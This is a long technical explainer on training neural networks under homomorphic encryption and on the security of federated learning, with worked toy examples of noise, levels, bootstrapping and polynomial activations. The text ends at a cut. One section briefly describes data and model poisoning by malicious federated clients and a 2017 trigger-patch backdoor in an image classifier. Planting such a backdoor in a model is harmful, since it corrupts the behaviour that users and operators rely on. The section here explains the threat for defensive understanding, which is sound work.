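# Training Neural Networks on Encrypted Data and the Security of Federated Learning

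## What encryption protects and what federated learning shares

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets those weights from examples, and the most useful examples are often ones their owners can't hand over, such as medical records, bank transactions and what people type on their phones. There are two broad ways around this. In encrypted training, the party doing the computing works on examples it cannot read. In federated learning, each owner keeps their examples, trains a copy of the model on them, and sends only the results to a central server.

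### One training step

Training repeats one small step a great many times. The network takes an example and produces a prediction. A loss function turns the gap between the prediction and the right answer into a single number, larger when the prediction is worse. The gradient is, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. The step then moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

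w ← w − η · ∇ℓ(w; b)

Here w is the weights, b is a small batch of examples, ℓ is the loss on that batch, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. The learning rate η is a small number that scales each update to the weights.

A simple example is a network that multiplies its input by a single weight, w. If w is 3 and the input is 2, the prediction is 6. If the right answer is 10, the squared-error loss is (6 − 10)² = 16 and the gradient is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. The gradient is negative, so a larger weight would lower the loss. With a learning rate of η = 0.05, the weight goes from 3 to 3.8, the prediction rises to 7.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. Training a real network works the same way with millions or billions of weights. The gradient is computed by backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers from the loss to the earliest weights.

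Both the input and the answer appear in the gradient, so whoever carries out the step has to calculate with the 2 and the 10. This matters for secrecy because ordinary software can do that only if it has both numbers in readable form.

### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Suppose a hospital rents a server from a cloud company and trains a model there on its patients' scans. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a paper from an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines three states of data, and the scans pass through all of them. Data is at rest when it is in storage, in transit when it is crossing a network, and in use when a processor is working on it.

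Ordinary disk encryption protects data at rest by storing it as ciphertext, a scrambled form that a thief who steals the disk can't turn back into plaintext, the readable form, without the key. However, *Encryption at rest and in transit*, arc42's reference page for software architects, points out that an attacker with a valid session on an encrypted database reads plaintext, because the database engine has already decrypted it.

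The usual protection for data in transit is TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. Under the IETF standard *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, only the two endpoints of a connection can see the data, and an attacker between them cannot alter it without detection. An eavesdropper can still see roughly how much data was sent. In the hospital's case, the endpoints are the hospital and the rented server, so TLS protects the data from every network along the route but not from the server.

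In ordinary training, the server must decrypt the data first because, according to IBM's explainer on the subject, applications can generally process only data that is unencrypted in memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium's list of those who could then read the data includes other applications on the machine, the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among several customers), system administrators, the service provider, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone who can physically reach the hardware. Even if a hospital encrypts every disk and every connection, its scans are still unencrypted on the machine that does the training.

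Some of those parties could change the data as well as read it. *Confidential computing*, Attoresi's briefing for the EU's data protection supervisor, describes both risks for data that a service processes in clear text, and notes that they matter more now that organisations have moved so much processing out of their own data centres. Security engineers distinguish confidentiality, which means that outsiders cannot read the data, from integrity, which means that nobody has wrongly changed the data or the computation. Encryption does not always provide both. TLS does for data in transit, which makes it easy to assume that all encryption does, and much of the trouble with federated learning comes from that assumption.

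### One round of federated averaging

Federated learning never uploads the data, so the rented server can't see it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They intended it for phones and tablets. What people type on a phone is excellent training data for a model that predicts the next word, but it also includes their passwords.

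In their scheme a central server holds the shared model, and the participating devices, the clients, each hold a local dataset. One round of their algorithm, federated averaging, goes like this:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights.
2. Each of these clients runs ordinary training steps on its own data, often several passes over it.
3. Each client sends its new weights back to the server. It could equally send the change from the old weights, its update, since the server knows where everyone started.
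4. The server averages what it receives, giving each client a say in proportion to the number of examples it trained on.

As a formula, with wₖ for the weights that client k sends back, nₖ for its number of examples and n for the total over the clients in the round:

new w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

In an example with three clinics, the model again has a single weight, which starts the round at 2.0. Clinic A trains on 100 examples and ends at 2.4, clinic B trains on 300 and ends at 2.8, and clinic C trains on 600 and ends at 2.1. The new shared weight, from which the next round starts, is 0.1 × 2.4 + 0.3 × 2.8 + 0.6 × 2.1 = 2.34. Working with updates gives the same answer, since the clinics' changes are +0.4, +0.8 and +0.1, their weighted average is +0.34, and 2.0 + 0.34 = 2.34. A plain average would be about 2.43. The weighted average is lower because clinic C has the most data and ended at the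 lowest value.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks generally doesn't produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average of a pair was a bad model when the two networks started from different random weights, but when they started from the same random weights, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. This is why the server begins every round by sending all participants the same weights.

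Phones train locally for long stretches to reduce the number of communication rounds. The team expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less, which made communication the bottleneck. The extra work on the device cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending a single gradient each time.

The server sees the clients' updates but not their training examples. McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will usually contain much less, and that the server has no reason to keep an update after applying it. This is correct as far as it goes, but their own footnote describes an update that still reveals private data. If the model's inputs are word counts and the client sends its gradient, the nonzero entries reveal exactly which words the user typed. As in the one-weight example above, the gradient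 has the input as a factor, so an input of zero gives a gradient of zero. The AEPD's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, which Spain's data protection authority wrote with its EU counterpart, therefore warns against treating the exchanged data as anonymous. Federated learning shares less than uploading the dataset would, but how much less depends on the model and the update.

### Encrypted training and encrypted updates

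Encryption can help in both settings, but it does quite different jobs in them, and a phrase like "encrypted learning" could mean either.

To train on encrypted data, the hospital encrypts its scans, keeps the key and sends only ciphertexts to the server. The server can run the training steps on these ciphertexts because the hospital uses homomorphic encryption, which permits arithmetic on ciphertexts. *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) explains that anyone who holds encryptions of two numbers can compute an encryption of their sum or product without decrypting anything. The one-weight step above uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so a server could in principle take an encrypted 2 and an encrypted 10 and compute an encrypted 3.8, which only the hospital could read.

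The learner in this arrangement never sees an unencrypted example, so all of training has to happen under encryption. According to *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026), this includes gradient computation, backpropagation and weight updates, repeated over many passes through the data. The paper's own results concern prediction on encrypted inputs, and it describes the encrypted training of deep networks as "largely underexplored".

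Encrypting only the updates takes much less computation than training on encrypted data. Each clinic trains on its own readable data, on its own machine, at normal speed, then encrypts its update before sending it. A protocol called secure aggregation lets the server add the updates without reading any individual one. In the three-clinic example, if each clinic scales its own change beforehand, the server only has to add the concealed values 0.04, 0.24 and 0.06.

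| Arrangement | Who can read the examples | What happens under encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on a rented server | The owner and the server | Storage and transport only |
| Training on encrypted data | The owner | Every training step |
| Federated learning with encrypted updates | Each client, for its own data | The combining of updates |

Readers can usually tell what a claim of "training on encrypted data" means by checking which machine held the unencrypted examples. If each participant's machine held that participant's examples, the claim refers to encrypted model updates.

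Neither arrangement covers the finished model once it is in use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, points out that people who query a model may still extract information about its training data, even if the training kept that data confidential.

### Curious parties, malicious parties and poisoning

Whether these methods are secure depends on how the other parties are expected to behave. Cryptographers mostly work with two assumptions. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn secrets from the data it handles, like a server that averages updates correctly but keeps a copy of each one to study later. A malicious party may do anything, including departing from the protocol, inventing numbers, and conspiring with others. A protocol can be secure against honest-but-curious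 parties but offer no protection against malicious ones, so a security claim means little unless the reader knows which kind it assumes.

A malicious participant in training can try to steal data. It can also try to spoil the model, which is called poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies examples. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its domestic and foreign partners, describes image datasets that are lists of web links, some of them to expired domains. Anyone who buys those domains controls what the links deliver. For one such dataset, effective poisoning could cost as little as 60 dollars.

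In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model's weights directly instead of corrupting training examples. In federated learning, this means sending the server an update whose values the attacker has chosen. This gives the attacker more freedom than data poisoning, which affects the update only through the gradients that training computes from the bad examples.

An attacker can use either route to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first such attack to 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and relabelled those pictures. The trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into the class the researchers had picked. An accuracy test can easily miss the backdoor because ordinary test pictures don't have the patch.

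Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process. Federated learning gives every client some of that control by design. Early on, McMahan and colleagues listed clients that send corrupted updates among the problems a deployed system must deal with, but left them outside the scope of their paper. The NSA guidance recommends encrypting data at rest, in transit and during processing, and treats poisoned data as a separate risk with its own remedies, such as screening the training data for anomalies. That separation makes sense because a client can send a corrupted update whether or not the update is encrypted.

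This raises two questions. The first is how large a network anyone has trained under encryption, how much data they used and how much computation it took. The second is what encryption can do for a federation when one of its members may be dishonest.

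## How a computer calculates on encrypted numbers

The size of the network that can be trained under encryption depends mainly on how much memory and computation each addition or multiplication on ciphertexts takes. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), homomorphic encryption takes between a hundred and a hundred thousand times the memory and computation of ordinary arithmetic. Much of this overhead comes from a small random error in every ciphertext. The error is necessary for security, and it grows as the server calculates.

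### A toy example

Today's main schemes rest on a problem that cryptographers call learning with errors. A toy version fits on paper. All its arithmetic is modulo 1000, so 1064 counts as 64 and −797 counts as 203. The hospital picks a secret number, s = 7. To encrypt a message m, which is a digit from 0 to 9, it picks a random number a and a small random error e, and computes

b = a · s + 100 · m + e (mod 1000)

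The ciphertext is the pair (a, b), and the noise is the error. The scale is the factor 100, which makes the message large enough to distinguish from the noise.

Suppose the hospital draws a = 123 and a noise of 3 to encrypt 2. Then 123 × 7 = 861, and 861 + 200 + 3 = 1064, which is 64 modulo 1000, so the ciphertext is (123, 64). To decrypt it, the hospital computes b − a · s = 64 − 861 = −797, which is 203 modulo 1000, then divides by 100 and rounds to 2. For the message 3, with a = 456 and a noise of −4, the ciphertext is (456, 488).

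The server can now add the two messages without knowing the secret. It adds the pairs, 123 + 456 and 64 + 488, and gets (579, 552). The hospital decrypts this by computing 579 × 7 = 4053, which counts as 53, and 552 − 53 = 499. Divided by 100 that is 4.99, which rounds to 5. (The server could also have added something of its own choosing, which matters once the server is malicious.)

The noise protects the secret. Without it, the encryption of 2 would have been (123, 61), and anyone who knew that it contained a 2 could work out that 123 · s must equal 861 modulo 1000, which only s = 7 satisfies. With noise, each ciphertext gives an attacker only an approximate equation, and nobody knows an efficient way to solve a large system of such equations.

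The toy example is far too small to be secure, because an attacker who knows what two or three ciphertexts contain can try all 1000 possible secrets. *TFHE Public-Key Encryption Revisited* gives a realistic example with 1024 secret numbers instead of the single 7, a modulus of 2⁶⁴ and noise of around 2³⁹. The random part a then becomes a list of 1024 numbers, and a · s becomes the sum of 1024 products.

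Decryption is correct only while the noise stays below half the scale (*The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, 2025), which is 50 in the toy example. Suppose the server takes the encrypted 2, which has a noise of 3, and adds sixteen encryptions of 0, each also with a noise of 3. The answer should still be 2, but the total noise is now 17 × 3 = 51. The hospital therefore gets 251, which rounds to 3, and it can't tell from the decryption that the answer is wrong.

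### Multiplication and levels

Multiplying two ciphertexts component by component does not multiply the messages inside them, as *Free-XOR TFHE via Lazy Bootstrapping* (2026) points out. The server has to multiply the two decryption formulas instead, with s left as an unknown:

(b₁ − a₁s)(b₂ − a₂s) = b₁b₂ − (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁) · s + a₁a₂ · s²

Multiplying two ciphertexts produces a result with three parts instead of the usual two, and decrypting it requires s² as well as the secret key s. The server can reduce the result to two parts only through a slow operation called a key switch.

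The product is also too large for the modulus, 1000. The toy ciphertexts hide 203 and 296, and 203 × 296 = 60,088, which encodes the right answer, 6, at a scale of 100 × 100.

Multiplication also increases the noise faster than addition does, because each message multiplies the other one's error. In this example, the errors of 3 and −4 happen to cancel almost completely. If the second error had been +4, the product would have been 203 × 304 = 61,712, or about 617 after division by 100. That is an error of 17, compared with 7 for addition.

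The usual remedy is to start with a larger modulus and reduce it as the calculation proceeds. With a modulus of 100,000, the product 60,088 fits. The server then divides everything by 100, including the modulus, which leaves about 601 modulo 1000, or about 6 at the usual scale. This step is called rescaling in CKKS, the scheme most common in machine learning. In *TUTTI*, Köstler and Guimarães (2026) describe the modulus as a product of many primes, where each rescaling divides the ciphertext by one prime and removes that prime from the modulus.

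The level of a ciphertext is how many more times in a row it can be multiplied. A toy modulus of 100,000 gives one level, and a modulus of 10 million gives two. Each multiplication uses one level, and a ciphertext with none left cannot be multiplied again (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026, *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*).

The important measure is therefore a computation's multiplicative depth, which is the length of its longest chain of multiplications where each feeds the next. A thousand separate products that the server then adds up have a depth of only 1. Computing x⁸ by multiplying by x seven times has a depth of 7, but squaring three times (x², x⁴, x⁸) gives the same result at a depth of 3. The one-weight training step from the previous section, done in the obvious order, has a depth of 3 because the server multiplies the weight by the input, then the prediction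 error by the input, and then the gradient by the learning rate.

Designers can't avoid the problem by choosing an enormous modulus, because a larger modulus with the same noise makes the secret easier to find. They must then use a longer secret, which slows down every operation.

### Bootstrapping

*PixCrypt* (2026) credits Rivest with the idea of computing on encrypted data and Craig Gentry with its first realisation. In 2009, Gentry introduced a way to refresh a worn-out ciphertext without decrypting it, which he called bootstrapping. The hospital gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key. The server then computes the decryption formula homomorphically, using the encrypted key in place of the real one. Because the key stays encrypted throughout, the result is a new ciphertext of the same message, and the server can continue to calculate on it.

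A scheme that can do this is fully homomorphic, meaning it can run computations of any length. Early implementations took up to half an hour for an operation on a single bit. In November 2026, Agulló-Domingo, Pascoe and colleagues measured about 2 milliseconds per bit for the TFHE scheme on a consumer graphics card (*High Throughput Meets Low Latency*).

The difficult part of decryption is taking the remainder modulo 1000, which is neither an addition nor a multiplication. In CKKS, the server first reinterprets the ciphertext under a much larger modulus, which restores the levels but shifts the hidden value by an unknown multiple of 1000. For the toy ciphertext (123, 64), 64 − 861 now gives −797 instead of 203.

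To remove that multiple, the server uses a sine wave that repeats every 1000, so the wave has the same height at −797 as at 203. Near zero a sine is almost a straight line, so its height gives back the message, provided the message is small compared with the modulus. (203 out of 1000 would be too large, and real parameters leave more room.) The server can only add and multiply, so it approximates the sine with a polynomial, which takes a long chain of multiplications. Bootstrapping therefore uses up levels too, and *BTS* (2021) explains that a ciphertext must start with more levels than bootstrapping consumes.

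CKKS bootstrapping restores levels but does not remove the error. CKKS never rounds the noise away, even at decryption, so the toy sum would decrypt to 4.99. Bootstrapping slightly increases the error in CKKS but reduces the noise in TFHE, according to *Bootstrapping for Dummies*, an explainer by Zama, which develops TFHE software. *Comparison and performance analysis of dynamic encrypted control approaches* (2025) traces the added error to the polynomial, which only approximates the remainder function. These errors accumulate over a long computation.

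For this reason, a bootstrapping time means little without the precision and the number of levels left afterwards. Agulló-Domingo's team refreshed 16,384 numbers in 4.82 milliseconds, which was a record, but with 7.4 bits of precision (an error of roughly one part in 170) and one level left. With larger parameters, the team reached 28.5 bits and 23 levels.

### Packing, rotations and key switching

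CKKS makes up for some of its extra computation by working on many numbers at once. It replaces a, b and s with polynomials, and the ring degree N is the number of coefficients in each. Multiplying two polynomials also multiplies their values at every point, so if the hospital stores its data as the values of a polynomial at certain points, one multiplication acts on all of the data. Each stored value occupies one slot, and a ring degree of N gives N/2 slots.

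*FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for fine-tuning a small language model on encrypted text, uses fairly typical settings. Its ring degree is 2¹⁶, or 65,536, which gives 32,768 slots. A ciphertext has 12 levels after bootstrapping, but the next bootstrapping needs 3 of them, leaving 9 for other calculations. The paper compares its own timings of the basic operations in PhantomFHE, an open-source library, with published figures for HEaaN, a closed-source library.

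| Operation on 32,768 numbers | PhantomFHE on an NVIDIA H200 | HEaaN on an NVIDIA RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two ciphertexts | 0.03 ms | 0.02 ms |
| Multiply by unencrypted numbers | 0.06 ms | 0.1 ms |
| Multiply two ciphertexts | 3.13 ms | 0.6 ms |
| Rotate the slots | 2.87 ms | 0.49 ms |
| Bootstrap | 476 ms | 60 to 137 ms, depending on the variant |

In both libraries, one bootstrapping takes at least as long as 100 multiplications. HEaaN is five to six times faster than PhantomFHE at multiplying and rotating ciphertexts, and roughly 3.5 to 8 times faster at bootstrapping, even though HEaaN ran on a consumer GPU and PhantomFHE on a data-centre one. Differences in running time between papers can therefore come from the software as much as from the method.

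Rotation is the surprising entry, because it only shifts every number a few slots along yet takes almost as much computation as a multiplication. Programs need it because adding or multiplying two ciphertexts only combines numbers in the same slot. To add up the four numbers in a ciphertext holding (1, 2, 3, 4), the server rotates it by two slots to get (3, 4, 1, 2) and adds the two ciphertexts, which gives (4, 6, 4, 6). It then rotates that result by one slot and adds again, so that every slot contains the total, 10.

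Rotation is slow because shifting the slots also scrambles the secret key. The result is a valid ciphertext under the scrambled secret, and the server has to convert it back to the original secret with a key switch. For this, the hospital publishes a switching key, which contains encryptions of the scrambled secret under the original one. In the toy example, the server needs b − a · s′, where s′ is the scrambled secret. It knows a and has an encryption of s′, so it can multiply the two, but if a is 123, this also multiplies the noise by 123. The switching key therefore contains encryptions of s′, 10 · s′ and 100 · s′. The server multiplies these by the digits 3, 2 and 1 respectively and adds the results, so no noise is multiplied by more than 9. Real schemes do the same with polynomials and much larger digits, and this splitting and recombining takes most of the time. The s² left over after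 multiplying two ciphertexts also needs a key switch, which is why that multiplication takes so much longer than multiplying a ciphertext by unencrypted numbers.

Neural networks consist largely of matrix products, in which every entry is a sum of many products. The multiplications work well slot by slot, but the sums need rotations. Adding up a row of 768 numbers in a ciphertext takes about ten rotations, and a network does this a huge number of times. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* reports that rotations account for more than half the computation in prediction on encrypted inputs. Köstler and Guimarães point to systems in which bootstrapping takes most of the time. Both can be true because bootstrapping itself includes many rotations.

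A better arrangement of the data can avoid most key switches. Zhang and colleagues counted the key switches needed to multiply a batch of 16 encrypted texts by three unencrypted weight matrices. An earlier method, which packed each text row by row, needed 102,480. Their method needed 480. It packed the texts by column and interleaved them, so that most of the numbers to be added sat in the same slot of different ciphertexts, where plain addition is enough. The speedup was 32 to 63 times, smaller than the 213-fold drop in key switches, because the other operations still take time.

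### CKKS, TFHE, BGV and BFV compared

TFHE works on one small value at a time. Its main advantage is that bootstrapping can use a lookup table to apply any function to the value while refreshing it. BGV and BFV are older schemes for exact whole numbers and, like CKKS, pack many numbers into each ciphertext. BFV places the message above the noise, as the toy scheme does, while BGV places it below. In a toy version of BGV, the hospital would put the message in the last digit and add noise only in multiples of 10. *D-6 FHE Scheme Comparison and Summary* sets out this difference in formulas.

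| | CKKS | TFHE | BGV and BFV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Approximate real or complex numbers | Exact bits and small integers | Exact integers |
| Packing | Tens of thousands per ciphertext | Usually one per ciphertext | Many per ciphertext |
| Non-linear functions | Polynomial approximations, or a function built into bootstrapping | Exact lookup tables during bootstrapping | Polynomials, and recently functions built into bootstrapping |
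| Speed | Highest output in bulk | Quick for single values, slow for many | Good for short computations, slow to bootstrap |

A neural network needs non-linear functions between its layers. A common one is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. TFHE can evaluate ReLU exactly, while CKKS traditionally approximates it with polynomials.

TFHE was usually considered better for processing one value quickly, and CKKS for processing many at once. Köstler and Guimarães report that conventional CKKS bootstrapping takes about nine seconds on a single processor core for 32,768 numbers. Their own method refreshes one number in 4.6 milliseconds on 32 processor threads, compared with 7.3 milliseconds for TFHE on the same machine. However, their method gives 6.5 bits of precision, and TFHE's time also includes applying an exact lookup table.

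On graphics cards, CKKS can process far more integers per second than TFHE. Agulló-Domingo and colleagues ran both schemes on the same RTX 4090 with lookup tables for six-bit integers. TFHE took 15.7 milliseconds for one integer, while CKKS took 31.4 milliseconds for 32,768 of them. TFHE was still quicker for a single value on the B200, a data-centre card.

Training needs fractions, which TFHE does not offer. In *Training TFHE-Based Neural Networks with Approximated Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Nicoletti, Pittorino and colleagues built 32-bit fractional numbers from TFHE's encrypted integers. On an NVIDIA A40 card, one multiplication took 0.25 seconds, with an error of up to 7.3 percent, and one exact addition took 0.96 seconds. The PhantomFHE timings above give about 15 millionths of a second per number for a CKKS multiplication, including a bootstrapping after each one. CKKS multiplication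 is therefore around 17,000 times faster per number. The timings come from different cards and the CKKS figure assumes full slots, but neither comes close to explaining the gap.

Some systems use CKKS or BGV for the matrix products and TFHE or a closely related scheme for the non-linear functions. The server then has to convert ciphertexts from one scheme to the other between layers. *SoK* (Bian, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 125 works, puts these hybrids in a separate category from computation on single values and computation on packed values.

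### The size of a ciphertext

Ciphertexts are much larger than the data they encrypt. An ordinary 32-bit number takes 4 bytes, but Nicoletti and colleagues report that its TFHE encryption takes 263,440 bytes, about 66,000 times as much. Most of that is the random part, a, since each b in the realistic example above comes with 1024 random numbers. A 32-bit number also needs several such ciphertexts because each holds only a few bits.

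Compression reduces the 263,440 bytes to 1,556. The random part of a new ciphertext contains no information about the message, so the hospital can generate it from a short random seed and send only the seed in its place. The server then uses the seed to regenerate the random part. *HE is all you need* describes this technique. The result of a calculation on ciphertexts can't be compressed this way, because no seed generates its random part. Compression therefore makes the upload smaller, but the server still needs enough memory for the full ciphertext.

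The compressed upload for MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits, is 73.2 gigabytes. The same pixels would take about 0.19 gigabytes as ordinary 32-bit numbers and about 12,400 gigabytes as uncompressed TFHE ciphertexts.

Packing makes CKKS far more efficient, but only when the slots are full. Twelve levels at around 50 bits each need a modulus of about 600 bits. With a ring degree of 2¹⁶, a ciphertext then takes up nearly 10 megabytes. If it holds 32,768 numbers, each takes up about 300 bytes, or 75 times its original size, but a single number encrypted alone would still take up nearly 10 megabytes.

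### What 128-bit security means

A scheme has 128-bit security if the best known attack would take about 2¹²⁸ basic operations. A machine that performs a billion billion operations per second would need around 11 trillion years to do that many. The same machine would need two weeks at 80 bits and 21 billion years at 119 bits. Encryption with 119-bit security is therefore not breakable in practice, though attacking it takes only 1/512 of the work needed at the 128-bit standard.

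The security level depends on the length of the secret, the size of the modulus, the amount of noise and the way the secret is chosen. Designers estimate how much computation every known attack would take, and choose parameters for which even the most efficient attack takes enough. These estimates can change. Köstler and Guimarães recalculated the attacks on secrets that consist mostly of zeros, which make bootstrapping faster, and found that a common formula had underestimated the work needed for one family of attacks by at least 25 bits. Their more exact estimate was one reason they could refresh a single number with a ring degree of 2¹³, where an earlier method had used 2¹⁵. A newly discovered attack would lower the estimate.

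A lower security target therefore makes computation faster, because it allows a smaller ring degree for the same modulus or more levels for the same ring degree. Nicoletti and colleagues point out that two earlier systems for encrypted training offer less than 128 bits of security, with Glyph at 80 and HE-SecureNet, one of the fastest, at 119. Their running times aren't directly comparable with results at 128 bits, because both systems would need larger parameters, and more time, to reach that level.

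## What training demands that prediction does not

A server that makes predictions on encrypted inputs can usually read the network's weights, and it runs each input through the layers once. Training is harder because the weights become encrypted as soon as they depend on encrypted data, and the server also has to work backwards through the layers and repeat the whole calculation hundreds or thousands of times. The server can't see whether the network is learning during this process.

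### One training step on ciphertexts

Consider a network with one input x, one hidden neuron and one output. The hidden neuron multiplies x by a weight w to get z, then applies the non-linear function z² + z to get a. *ReBoot* (Pirillo and Colombo, 2026) uses the same function in place of ReLU to train networks under CKKS. The output is v·a, where v is a second weight. The loss is half the squared error, so its gradient with respect to the output is the prediction minus the target.

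Suppose x is 2, the target is 4, w is 0.5, v is 1.5 and the learning rate is 0.01. The last column of the table gives the multiplicative depth so far.

| Calculation | Result | Depth so far |
|---|---|---|
| z = w · x | 1 | 1 |
| a = z² + z | 2 | 2 |
| prediction = v · a | 3 | 3 |
| error = prediction − target | −1 | 3 |
| gradient for v = error · a | −2 | 4 |
| gradient for a = error · v | −1.5 | 4 |
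| gradient for z = (2z + 1) · gradient for a | −4.5 | 5 |
| gradient for w = x · gradient for z | −9 | 6 |
| new w = w − 0.01 · gradient for w | 0.59 | 7 |

The other weight, v, becomes 1.52, and the network's next prediction for the same input is 3.91. A server only making predictions would have finished after the third row.

The first difference, in the first row, is whether the server can read the weights. In prediction, it multiplies an encrypted input by an unencrypted weight. In training, the first update adds an encrypted gradient to every weight, so all the weights are ciphertexts from the second step on, even if they started as public values. In the PhantomFHE timings in the previous section, multiplying two ciphertexts took about 50 times as long as multiplying a ciphertext by unencrypted numbers. The faster multiplication doesn't save any depth, though, because each kind uses up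 one level, according to *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026).

The backward pass then raises the depth from 3 to 7. It also takes memory, because the server has to keep x, z and a as ciphertexts until the backward pass uses them again. With many neurons per layer, v becomes a matrix, and the backward pass needs that matrix with its rows and columns swapped. An ordinary program can read the stored matrix in the other direction, but a server with packed ciphertexts would have to move the numbers into new slots, which takes many rotations. ReBoot avoids this by alternating between two layouts, so that each matrix product comes out in the layout the next one needs. One of the two kinds of product takes an extra multiplication to blank out unwanted slots, so a ReBoot step with one hidden layer has a depth of 8 instead of 7.

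The third difficulty is that each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Computing the new w uses seven levels, so a thousand steps would need a depth of around 7,000, and no practical modulus is large enough for that. ReBoot therefore bootstraps the weights at the end of every step. For a network with two hidden layers, Pirillo and Colombo chose parameters with 27 levels, of which the training step uses 11 and bootstrapping uses the other 16. Bootstrapping takes up to 86 percent of the running time.

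Some earlier systems avoided bootstrapping by sending the weights back to the client, who decrypted, re-encrypted and returned them. This is much less work for the server, but the client has to stay online throughout training and the weights have to cross the network repeatedly. Pirillo and Colombo therefore rule out this approach for a cloud service.

CKKS bootstrapping adds a small error each time, which could push the weights further from their correct values with every step. Pirillo and Colombo tested this by running the same training with and without encryption for 400 steps, on a network with three hidden layers. The encrypted weights lost a lot of precision at the first bootstrapping but then stayed within about 10⁻¹¹ of the unencrypted ones, so the approximate arithmetic of CKKS did not limit training at these settings.

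### Polynomials in place of ReLU, softmax and the loss

CKKS offers only addition and multiplication, so the server has to replace every other function with a polynomial. For prediction, the polynomial must follow the original function closely because the network learned its weights with that function. A network trained from scratch can use a less accurate polynomial because its weights adapt to that polynomial during training. For example, z² + z approximates ReLU poorly (for z = 3 it gives 12 instead of 3), but its low degree adds only one level per layer.

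The last layer of a classifier normally uses softmax, which turns the network's scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. Under CKKS, this would take one polynomial to approximate the exponential and another to approximate the division.

Designers mostly avoid softmax by choosing a different loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, also needs logarithms. Pirillo and Colombo leave out softmax and use squared error, whose gradient needs only a subtraction and therefore uses no levels. They point out that this gradient has the same form as that of cross-entropy when the network ends in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any score into a number between 0 and 1.

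*Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* keeps the sigmoid and reduces the work by treating the final function and the loss as a single function. The backward pass uses only the derivative of the loss with respect to the last score, not the loss itself. For logistic regression, a single-layer network with a sigmoid output, that derivative is the sigmoid of the score, minus the label. One polynomial for the sigmoid is therefore enough, and evaluating it takes four levels.

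### What happens outside the interval

A polynomial can follow a sigmoid closely on a chosen interval, but not everywhere. The sigmoid levels off at 0 and 1, while every polynomial that isn't constant eventually heads for plus or minus infinity. For example, take

p(z) = 0.5 + 0.2z − 0.004z³

For z between −5 and 5, this approximation stays within about 0.06 of the sigmoid. At z = 7 it gives 0.53, while the sigmoid gives 0.999, and at z = 10 it gives −1.5.

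Such an error spoils only one answer in prediction, but in training it can lead to larger errors at later steps. Suppose a logistic regression with one weight, w = 5, sees the input 2 with the label 1. The score z is 10, the true sigmoid is almost exactly 1, and the weight should barely change. The polynomial instead gives −1.5, so the gradient is (−1.5 − 1) × 2 = −5. At a learning rate of 0.5, the weight rises to 7.5 and the score to 15, which is further outside the interval. The score then rises to 37 and 428 over the next two steps.

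*Revisiting ML Training* reports the same failure on real data. The model was a logistic regression trained on Adult, a standard census dataset, and its polynomial was accurate for scores between −7 and 7. Training went well for about a thousand steps. By step 1080 the scores ranged from −15 to 10, and six steps later they had reached nearly −4,000. The run ended with numbers too large for the computer to represent.

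A wider interval would help, but a polynomial of the same degree fits it less well. For degree-7 polynomials fitted to the sigmoid, the paper lists largest errors of 0.02 on the interval from −7 to 7, 0.06 from −10 to 10, and 0.19 from −20 to 20. A higher degree would reduce the error but require more depth.

Designers have usually guessed the interval by running sample inputs through the network and seeing how large the values get. Kern and colleagues showed that this is unsafe even for prediction. They searched for small changes to ordinary images that would push a value out of its interval, and ruined the output for up to 47 percent of the images in one test. They solve this by calculating guaranteed bounds on every value from the network's weights before building the encrypted version. A server that trains under encryption can't calculate these bounds, because it can't read the weights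 and they change at every step.

### A guarantee that training converges

*Revisiting ML Training*, from May 2026, gives the first convergence results for training with such polynomials. The results start from the fact that the altered gradient is the exact gradient of a different loss, g, instead of the original loss, f. The server is therefore minimising g, and the question is how far the minimum it approaches can be from the minimum of f.

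The first theorem assumes that f is strongly convex, which means bowl-shaped with at least a certain curvature μ. It also assumes that f and g differ by at most α, and their gradients by at most ζ, wherever the weights go. After enough steps, the final weights w satisfy

f(w) − (lowest value of f) ≤ 2α + (ρ + ζ)² / 2μ

The server chooses ρ, a target for how flat g should be at the point training reaches. Halving ρ requires four times as many steps. The errors α and ζ come from the polynomials, and further training does not reduce them. If α is 0.01, ζ and ρ are both 0.05, and μ is 0.5, the final loss is at most 0.03 above the lowest possible. With unlimited steps, this bound would fall only to 0.0225.

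The Adult run doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem requires g to have a lowest value and the altered loss fell towards minus infinity outside the interval. Such a guarantee is therefore useful only if the scores can be kept inside the interval.

The paper does this by adding a barrier to the loss, a term that rises steeply as the weights approach a chosen size:

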